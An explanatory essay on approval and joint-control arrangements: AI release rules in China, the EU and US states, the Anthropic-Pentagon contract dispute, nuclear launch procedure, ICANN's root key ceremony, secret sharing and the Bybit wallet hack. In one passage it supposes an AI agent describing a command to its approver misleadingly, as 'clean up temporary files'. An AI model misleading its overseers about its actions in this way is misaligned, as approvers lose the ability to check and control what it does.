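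Registration in China is in effect an approval, because officials can send an application back and a company that must register cannot lawfully open its service until it has done so. Much of the testing looks for forbidden political content, so approval is weak evidence that a model could not help a hacker. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do not cover training or most internal use.

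In Europe the company decides whether to release a model, and officials can intervene later. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission about such a model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release, but do not have to wait for an answer.

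On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself. It can do so if a model's documentation is inadequate or if its scientific panel issues an alert, The Next Web reports. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no comparable power. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. It presents the law as a first step and calls for California to strengthen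 its ability to evaluate models.

SB 53 also requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, so it can turn a company's own approval rule into a legal duty. If Northmere's published framework required four members of the safety group to approve each release, a release with only three approvals could break state law. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company of this kind, but the lawsuit would be public.

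New York's RAISE Act will apply a similar approach from January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban. Even under that version, the company would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to challenge its judgement.

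### What a government adds as an approver

The best reason to give government officials a vote is that they do not earn more when a model sells well, whereas the executives who approve releases at OpenAI and Anthropic normally gain from them. Officials may also have classified information about what hostile hackers are trying to do, and they can compare models from competing companies. A company's staff could force its board to back down by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they have much less power over a government department.

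Some companies accept the principle, including Anthropic, which wrote in its statement protesting the withdrawal of Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting models before release "just like an FDA drug". A second article in Just Security argues that the review should be binding and that the order's classified tests are a solid basis for this.

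Government reviewers depend on the company more for their evidence than for their pay. Anthropic has promised to put its own technical staff alongside government evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. This will probably improve the tests, since the company knows its models best, but it also makes the company and the government more likely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

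Governments also have their own reasons to approve a release. In May, Trump pulled an earlier draft of the executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. An official who shares that worry might approve a dangerous model even without a financial stake in it.

### Secret and discretionary consent

The Fable 5 case shows how such a power can go wrong in the other direction. The government acted on one company's report, without an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The AI newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the worst version of a licensing system. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with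 comparable cyber capabilities.

Because the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders could not rule out a political motive for the export controls. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. This does not prove that the administration acted out of spite. The original report came from Amazon, which had little reason to invent a problem because it was a major investor in Anthropic.

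*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how officials could abuse control over releases. They could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the Center is a left-leaning organization that opposes Trump on much else. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar worry about any administration that inherits this control.

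The centre also says the export controls starkly contradict the executive order's disclaimer. That is too strong as a reading of the text, since the disclaimer covers only one section and the order preserves other legal powers, but it is a fairer description of the practice. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who has since joined OpenAI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

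Secrecy may also help the largest companies. They commented on the draft framework, while Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners would be. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published. A small company that does not know whether its model is covered cannot prepare for a review or tell its investors how long one might take.

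The disadvantage could be smaller than it sounds, because companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework and avoid the delay. It would matter most to a small company that was catching up, which would face a process its competitors had helped to shape just as its model became good enough to compete.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate these risks and proportionate remedies for them. A targeted remedy for Fable might have been to order Anthropic to block the reported technique within a few days, with a wider suspension if it failed. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override the restriction.

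Governments have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. The government could still publish which officials must agree, how long they have, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal. It would also need to decide what happens if nobody answers by the deadline. An understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model for months if silence blocks a release, or miss a dangerous one if silence permits it. A reasonable compromise would be to let a company release a model on its own servers unless a named official objects in writing, but require explicit approval before it publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

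## Who approves the military use of AI

The US Defense Department requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three to approve them again before use. The rule covers weapons, not general-purpose models, so whether the military may put a company's model to a new use can depend on their contract. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over two uses that their contract prohibited.

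### Three signatures, twice

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
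| Approval before fielding | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Waiver of either review | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, if any one of these four officials asks |

All three must approve at each stage, so a weapon that passes both reviews has six approvals from four people. A nuclear launch requires fewer, since the president alone can order one. The Department of Defense also required three approvals at each stage under an earlier version of the directive, but one came from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs instead of the Vice Chairman.

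The officials mostly check a design and some plans before development. Before fielding, they check test results from realistic conditions and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The military must get both approvals again if it later makes a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets.

The four officials have different jobs, so one may notice a problem that another would miss. But they all serve the same president, and they rely partly on the same staff work. A working group from the department's legal, testing and other offices advises them. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the group would "put the paper package together" and the senior reviewers would decide. If the package left out a failed test, all three reviewers might miss it.

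### Weapons that skip the review

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the three signatures, because an operator selects their targets, although the software may find and rank possible targets first. An officer who accepts 50 suggested targets in an hour is presumably still selecting them under this definition, but may check them no more carefully than a tired programmer checks an AI agent's permission requests.

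The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision and fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, as well as non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, which can include jamming. Cyber capabilities are outside the directive altogether. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network on its own would therefore need none of these signatures, even though frontier models' most alarming advances have been in cyber attack.

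It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the original directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). One reason may be that the reviews don't cover early research, prototypes or field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still experimental in 2023.

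The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for waivers. The office that can grant these waivers also approved the 2023 directive. Some emergency route is reasonable, but waivers would be safer if they expired after 90 days.

Like the military, civilian agencies let a single official waive the normal safeguards, although the military requires more people to approve a weapon. Under rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, an agency's chief AI officer could waive required safeguards for a "high-impact" use, meaning one with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing.

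### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppose Northmere's contract lets the army use its model to translate documents but not to choose targets. Northmere and the army must both agree to change the contract before the army can use the model to choose targets. If the contract instead allows every lawful use, the army can decide without asking Northmere.

Anthropic had a contract of the more restrictive kind. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes its history. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed some offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because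 it couldn't see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

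As part of Anthropic's argument, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon argued that the government should make military decisions within the law and a supplier should not add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, negotiated for the department. He said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He had good reason to object, because a commander cannot wait for a software company to answer the phone. But the call he described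 would have relaxed an existing limit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

Michael's position also makes him one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed. If Anthropic had dropped its limit on autonomous weapons, a weapon built around Claude would still have needed approval from all three, unless it was exempt or had a waiver. Directive 3000.09 offers no similar protection against mass surveillance. Existing law would still have applied, but Amodei complained that the law had fallen behind the technology.

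### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

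Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

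More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose at least half, and possibly all, of its defence-related revenue, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it, and had punished the company without first giving it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government had conceded that Claude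 was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

The federal appeals court in Washington had already weighed the harms differently in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion under the other law. It said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a conflict.

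On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Under this law the risk can come from "any person", which is a much easier test to meet than requiring an "adversary". The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

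The evidence of retaliation in Lin's order is strong, especially Michael's friendly email the day after the designation. The order also weakens the case that Claude was unreliable. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. But the appeals court had to answer a narrower question. A buyer who doubts that a product will work in a war also has an ordinary reason to exclude it, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

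Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the decision, arguing that it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

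A win in court might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because neither ruling requires the department to buy it. In October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

### Is a supplier's refusal a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic did have something like a veto over two uses of Claude, because the contract could not change without its consent, but it had no such power over the military's use of AI in general. Hegseth himself had told the company at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

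OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman then told his staff that they might support one military operation and oppose another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quoted. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

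Because of the refusal, the Pentagon lost some months of work and a model that Hegseth himself had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". That loss might make officials reconsider a use they did not much need. But the refusal only delayed the military, which could keep using Claude for most of that time.

A supplier's refusal also has less effect than an official's. One refusal is enough to stop a weapon that three officials must all approve, but when the Pentagon can buy from any of four companies, it needs only one of them to agree. If each company independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only once in 16 times. The real chance is probably lower, because each company has seen what happened to Anthropic and knows that a rival's refusal could bring it new business.

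A company's refusal would have more effect if no other company had a comparable model, or if all the leading companies refused together. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the appeals court, but only in a personal capacity. Even a united refusal might fail, because the government could try to compel a company to supply its model, as Hegseth threatened to do.

A company could also train a model to refuse certain tasks, so the limit would not depend on the customer keeping a promise. Trained refusals are harder to ignore than a contract, but the appeals court counted Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason to exclude it. Buyers who want a model without those restrictions will look elsewhere.

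Congress could make the limits much harder to avoid by writing them into law. For example, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would apply no matter which company supplied the model, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer permit that surveillance.

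## How nuclear weapons, internet keys and digital money are put under joint control

In the United States one person can order the use of nuclear weapons, but it takes several people to launch them. The internet's most important signing key can be used only when at least three people from outside the organizations that manage it are in the room. Some companies that hold digital money cannot move large sums until several employees have signed. The people whose participation is required in these arrangements do not always have a say in the decision.

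| System | Who makes the decision | Who must act together to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | The president alone | On land, at least two of five launch crews; on a submarine, reportedly four officers |
| The internet's root key | ICANN, the nonprofit that manages it | At least three of seven outside key holders, together with staff |
| The Bybit exchange's wallet in 2025 | At least three of six signers | Nobody; software moves the money once it has the signatures |

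### How a US launch order works

The U.S. president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress or any military leader, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman took this sole authority partly to limit what his generals could do.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how later presidents loosened the rule and then tightened it again. In the 1950s Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him in time. In 1961 an adviser warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Presidents gradually withdrew these permissions, and the last formal one apparently ended in 1992.

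Two controls make it hard to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Under the two-person rule, anyone working on a weapon or on a critical step in launching one must be accompanied by a second person qualified to notice a mistake or sabotage. Since the 1960s, American weapons have also had coded locks, known as permissive action links. Submarines got a similar control later, and until 1997 some crews that had lost contact with their commanders could technically still have launched their missiles.

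If the United States detected incoming missiles, a launch would go roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the missiles, and officers assess the warning and bring the president into an emergency conference. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which would leave the president less than ten to decide.
2. The president hears from whichever advisers are available. He can choose a strike from a book of prepared plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the "football", or wait.
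3. He identifies himself to a command centre, probably at the Pentagon, with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code proves who he is. It does not unlock any weapons.
4. The command centre sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.
5. The crews compare the message with codes from their own locked safes. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles and turn their launch keys together.

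Land-based missiles could leave within two minutes of the crews receiving the order, and nobody can recall them.

Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and each crew votes for a launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still fly if three entire crews, or six officers, refused. Because both officers in a crew must turn their keys for it to vote, four officers could in principle stop the launch, but only if each belonged to a different crew.

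This is a 2-of-5 rule, and it mainly protects against a crew acting alone. It gives the officers little power to block a presidential order, and they have little basis for doing so. A crew in an underground bunker can check that an order is genuine, but it does not know why the president gave it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but as Knight-Boyle explains, they presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. The penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be death.

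### Who could object to the order

The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, and senior officers at the command centre would know much more than the crews. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, the officers would ask questions and bring in other advisers. He thought it implausible that they would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service similarly expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

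This is some reassurance if a president suddenly decides to start a war, but less if a president behaves erratically during a war already under way, when a strike is easier to justify and there may be no time for questions. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that there is not much protection in that case.

Officials have sometimes tried to add their own approval to a president's launch order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither instruction created a veto, because officers would not have been obliged to follow it. Milley later told Congress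 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. They generally accept that a president could not consult Congress while enemy missiles were in the air, but there might be time to do so before a first strike in less extreme circumstances. Several bills introduced in 2025 would restrict first use, though Dumbacher thinks such legislation is unlikely to move forward.

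### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, whose batteries had run down. It carried one nuclear torpedo. In the familiar version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it but needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear war by refusing.

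Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who was on board and whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all", but then controlling his anger, consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and deciding to surface. Orlov describes a consultation rather than a vote in which Arkhipov alone said no.

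The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls Orlov's account of the torpedo order "controversial". In his only known public statement about the episode, Arkhipov was plainly unhappy that the story had come out, and he played down both his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. In his version, the danger came at the surface, when an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Savitsky might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once they were under water, Arkhipov said, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

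Arkhipov's denial does not settle the matter, because he saw the torpedo story as part of a campaign to discredit Soviet commanders and had a reason to minimize it. Peace News, an antiwar publication, compared Orlov's account with those of two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov. In all three accounts, Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind. Peace News also says that Savitsky needed the other two senior officers' consent to fire, and that Arkhipov probably helped to change his mind.

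There is fairly good evidence for the order to prepare the torpedo, but weaker evidence that one man's veto stopped it. If Peace News is right about the rule, the three officers on B-59 had to agree on the decision itself, which American launch crews never do. But the officers were hardly independent, because they were in the same submarine with the same pursuers overhead, and the same misunderstanding could have convinced them all. Arkhipov's seniority to Savitsky in the flotilla may have helped, because he could disagree without defying a superior.

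### A key that signs for the internet

When somebody types the name of their bank's website, the domain name system finds the address of the bank's computer. Digital signatures let other computers check that nobody has tampered with that address. A private key, which its owner must keep secret, produces each signature, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

These checks start from one key, called the root key. ICANN manages it and uses it to sign the keys of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the top-level list in the address book. Verisign then uses those keys to sign the list's contents. A thief who copied the root key could sign false keys and, with enough control over network traffic, might send people to a fake bank without their computers detecting it.

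ICANN uses the root key in a formal ceremony about every three months, at one of two secure sites in the United States. *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) and *Key Ceremony Roles* (IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root zone) describe the main steps.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
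2. At the ceremony, two staff members open two safes. One contains the sealed device that stores the root key. The other contains smart cards in deposit boxes, and the outside key holders bring the keys to those boxes.
3. Three key holders' smart cards go into the device, one after another, to activate it.
4. A laptop reads Verisign's file and displays its fingerprint, a code that would change if anybody altered the file. To make the code easier to read aloud, the laptop also shows it as 32 words. At one ceremony they began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".
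5. A Verisign representative proves their identity and reads out the words from Verisign's own copy, while everybody else compares them with the screen.
6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

The administrator follows a script, and a witness records every departure from it. An outside auditor attends, and ICANN streams the ceremony live. One signature takes at least a dozen people, most of whom are there to make secret misuse difficult.

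Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating the device that stores the key requires three of seven key holders, none of whom may work for ICANN, for the affiliate that operates the key or for Verisign. The smart cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes. A thief would still need the device and several cards, which are kept in locked boxes inside a safe.

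A ceremony can go ahead with up to four key holders absent, but ICANN tries to have at least four attend in case one cannot complete the job. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a key holder recalls that a broken safe lock once caused a two-day delay. The key holder also worries that both sites are in one country, whose government could keep foreign key holders out.

### What the key holders decide

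The key holders decide very little. They never handle the root key, and ICANN's staff do the signing. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the key holders are expected to watch the ceremony, give feedback and report to the wider internet community on whether staff conducted it properly. A key holder who saw the wrong words on the screen should object, but key holders aren't asked for their opinions on internet policy.

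They can leave policy to others partly because the key has a narrow use. ICANN may use it only to sign the root zone's list of keys, or to prove that it holds the key. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, so a wrongly signed list would not stay valid for long.

Replacing the root key is a much bigger decision, because computers around the world need to recognize the new key before the old one stops working. *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) explains how ICANN first made this decision. The change was due on 11 October 2017, but ICANN postponed it after seeing confusing signals from the servers at the root of the system. It studied the signals and proposed a new date, and the change took place in October 2018. Key holders took part in the ceremonies that used the new key, but ICANN's board had approved the date of the switch in September.

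A second change followed on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, which runs Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN completed the change as planned and was investigating reports of problems on some systems.

ICANN's side also keeps some control over the rule, because the operator maintains the list of key holders and a policy committee can approve changes to the policy or exceptions to it. The key holders' independence therefore depends partly on the organization they are supposed to check, although the audience and the outside auditor would make it hard to replace them all unnoticed.

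### Splitting a secret between several people

ICANN also keeps encrypted backups of the root key in case a disaster destroys its equipment. Seven other outsiders each hold a share of the key that decrypts the backups. Recovering that key takes any five of the seven shares. The standard method for splitting a secret like this is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

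As a smaller example, suppose Northmere wants to split the secret number 5 among three people so that any two can recover it. It uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10 as hours do on a clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3.

Northmere draws a line that has the secret as its value at x = 0. It picks the slope at random from the numbers 0 to 10. Suppose it picks 3:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 11)

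Each person receives one point on the line.

| Person | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| Tom | 2 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 0 |
| Amira | 3 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 3 |

Northmere then destroys its own copies of the secret and the slope. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Suppose Priya and Tom meet. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value goes from 8 to 0, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. They go back one step from Priya's point and get 8 − 3 = 5, the secret.

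Priya and Amira can also recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value changes by 3 − 8 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. A change of 6 over two steps gives a slope of 3 again, so the secret is again 5.

Priya learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. She knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8, but the slope could be any number from 0 to 10. If the secret were 5, the slope would be 3, and if it were 10, the slope would be 9, because 10 + 9 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and Northmere chose the slope at random, so her share does not make any secret more likely than another. Without the wrapping, and with no negative numbers, she could infer from a share of 8 that the secret was at most 8.

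A real secret is an enormous number, but the method is the same. To require five people instead of two, Northmere would use a curve that takes five points to determine.

Secret sharing prevents one person from recovering a secret alone, but it has limits. If Tom lied and gave his share as 1, he and Priya would calculate a secret of 4, with no sign of an error. If two of the three shares were lost, nobody could recover the secret. Once people have recovered it, whoever controls the computer they used may be able to copy it. Secret sharing also doesn't restrict what people do with the secret, or stop Priya and Tom from recovering a key because they both believe a false story about why somebody needs it.

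### Wallets that need several signatures

Digital money is easy to steal because whoever has the private key to an ordinary wallet can send its contents anywhere, and the owner often can't get them back. A multi-signature wallet reduces this risk by giving each signer a separate key. The money is controlled by a program on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. The program moves the money only when it has enough valid signatures.

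Unlike the people in the Shamir example, the signers never have to assemble a secret in one place. The wallet also records which keys approved each transaction. A thief who steals one key from a wallet that needs three cannot take the money.

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept a large reserve in a wallet like this. On 21 February 2025, three of its six signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that their signatures were valid, but that North Korean hackers had swapped the transaction for one that gave them control of the wallet. The hackers emptied it of about $1.46 billion in under three minutes. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time.

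### How the hackers deceived the signers

The hackers started with Safe{Wallet}, the outside service that Bybit's staff used to prepare and sign transactions. Earlier that month they had tricked one of the service's developers and taken over his computer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. From there they changed the code of the service's website.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did. The site worked normally for other customers, but when a Bybit signer prepared a transaction from the reserve wallet, the code saved a copy and sent a different transaction to the signer's device to be signed. It then restored the original details, so the other signers apparently saw the transfer they expected on the website.

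The substitute also looked a bit like a transfer. The hackers had named its main function "transfer" and set the amount to zero. But it made the wallet run the hackers' code as if it were the wallet's own, and that code changed the address where the wallet looked up its rules. The wallet then followed the hackers' rules, and they no longer needed anybody at Bybit to sign.

A signer could in theory have caught this, because the request contained a 1 where an ordinary transfer would have had a 0. But most of the rest was long strings of letters and digits, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January. Rivas and colleagues think the signers trusted the website and signed without carefully checking what their devices showed them.

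Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised interface, which made this a common-cause error. The hackers did not have to steal the signers' keys or bribe anyone. If Bybit had required all six signatures, the other three signers would have seen the same false screen and quite likely signed too.

Rivas and colleagues suggest some more useful changes. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that only made transfers, so that no signature could change the wallet's rules. It could have given signers devices that showed transactions in a more readable form, although these still cannot explain every complex transaction. It could also have had a separate service check each transaction against preset limits, which would have given signers another chance to find out what they were signing.

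The root key ceremony already has a check of this kind. Verisign's representative reads out the fingerprint from Verisign's own copy of the file, so the words will not match if somebody has swapped the file on its way to ICANN. Nobody made an equivalent comparison at Bybit.

### What AI companies could copy

AI companies could make their approvals as specific as those in the root key ceremony. If Northmere's safety group approves "the new model", engineers may still change its weights, instructions or safeguards before the launch. Northmere could instead calculate one fingerprint from the files for all three and have the approvers sign that. Its servers would block public access to any version with a different fingerprint.

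This would be a nuisance because companies often change a chatbot's instructions and filters. Northmere would have to decide which changes needed the full group and which needed only a second engineer, as with existing controls on model weights. It should also record who approved each version and let the board see the record, even if it cannot broadcast the meeting.

Bybit's mistake is easy to repeat with AI agents. Suppose an agent asks permission to run a command and describes it as "clean up temporary files". An approver who sees only that description is in much the same position as Bybit's signers. Approvers should see the command itself, in software the agent cannot alter, and preferably with an explanation from a separate system.

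The voting rule for missile crews is a poor model for releasing an AI system. Two crews can launch even if the other three refuse, presumably so that an enemy attack or a few refusals cannot stop the country from responding. But a company can nearly always wait for an absent approver to return.

The larger difference is that key holders check facts that everyone in the room can verify: whether the 32 words match and whether the staff followed the script. Northmere's safety group has to judge whether its safeguards will hold up against millions of users, some of whom will try to break them, and two careful people can read the same tests and reasonably disagree. Three key holders' cards are therefore good evidence that a ceremony went properly, but three signatures on a release show only that three people found the evidence convincing.

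ICANN's postponement of its first key change is a closer comparison. ICANN had ambiguous evidence, and a mistake could have cut many people off from much of the internet. It waited a year, then made the change and found that network operators were well prepared. They may have been ready all along, in which case the delay was unnecessary, or they may have used the extra year to prepare.

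## How the risk changes with the number of approvers

Suppose five people must all approve a dangerous action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes. If their mistakes are independent, all five will say yes once in 100,000 times. If 30% of each person's mistakes come from a cause that misleads all five at once, all five will say yes about 3 times in 100, and adding more approvers will hardly change that.

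All the inputs in these calculations are illustrative, because AI companies do not publish how often their approvers are wrong. The calculations can show which rules help and why, but not how much risk any real company is taking.

### Any one, all or some

Let p be the chance that an approver accepts a proposed action if the action is dangerous. This is not the chance of a disaster, since most proposed actions may be safe. For now, assume that p is 10% for every approver and that their mistakes are independent.

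The weakest rule lets any one of n people go ahead alone. This is how changes to Grok's instructions worked in practice in May 2025. Each person makes the right decision with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case the dangerous action goes ahead, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

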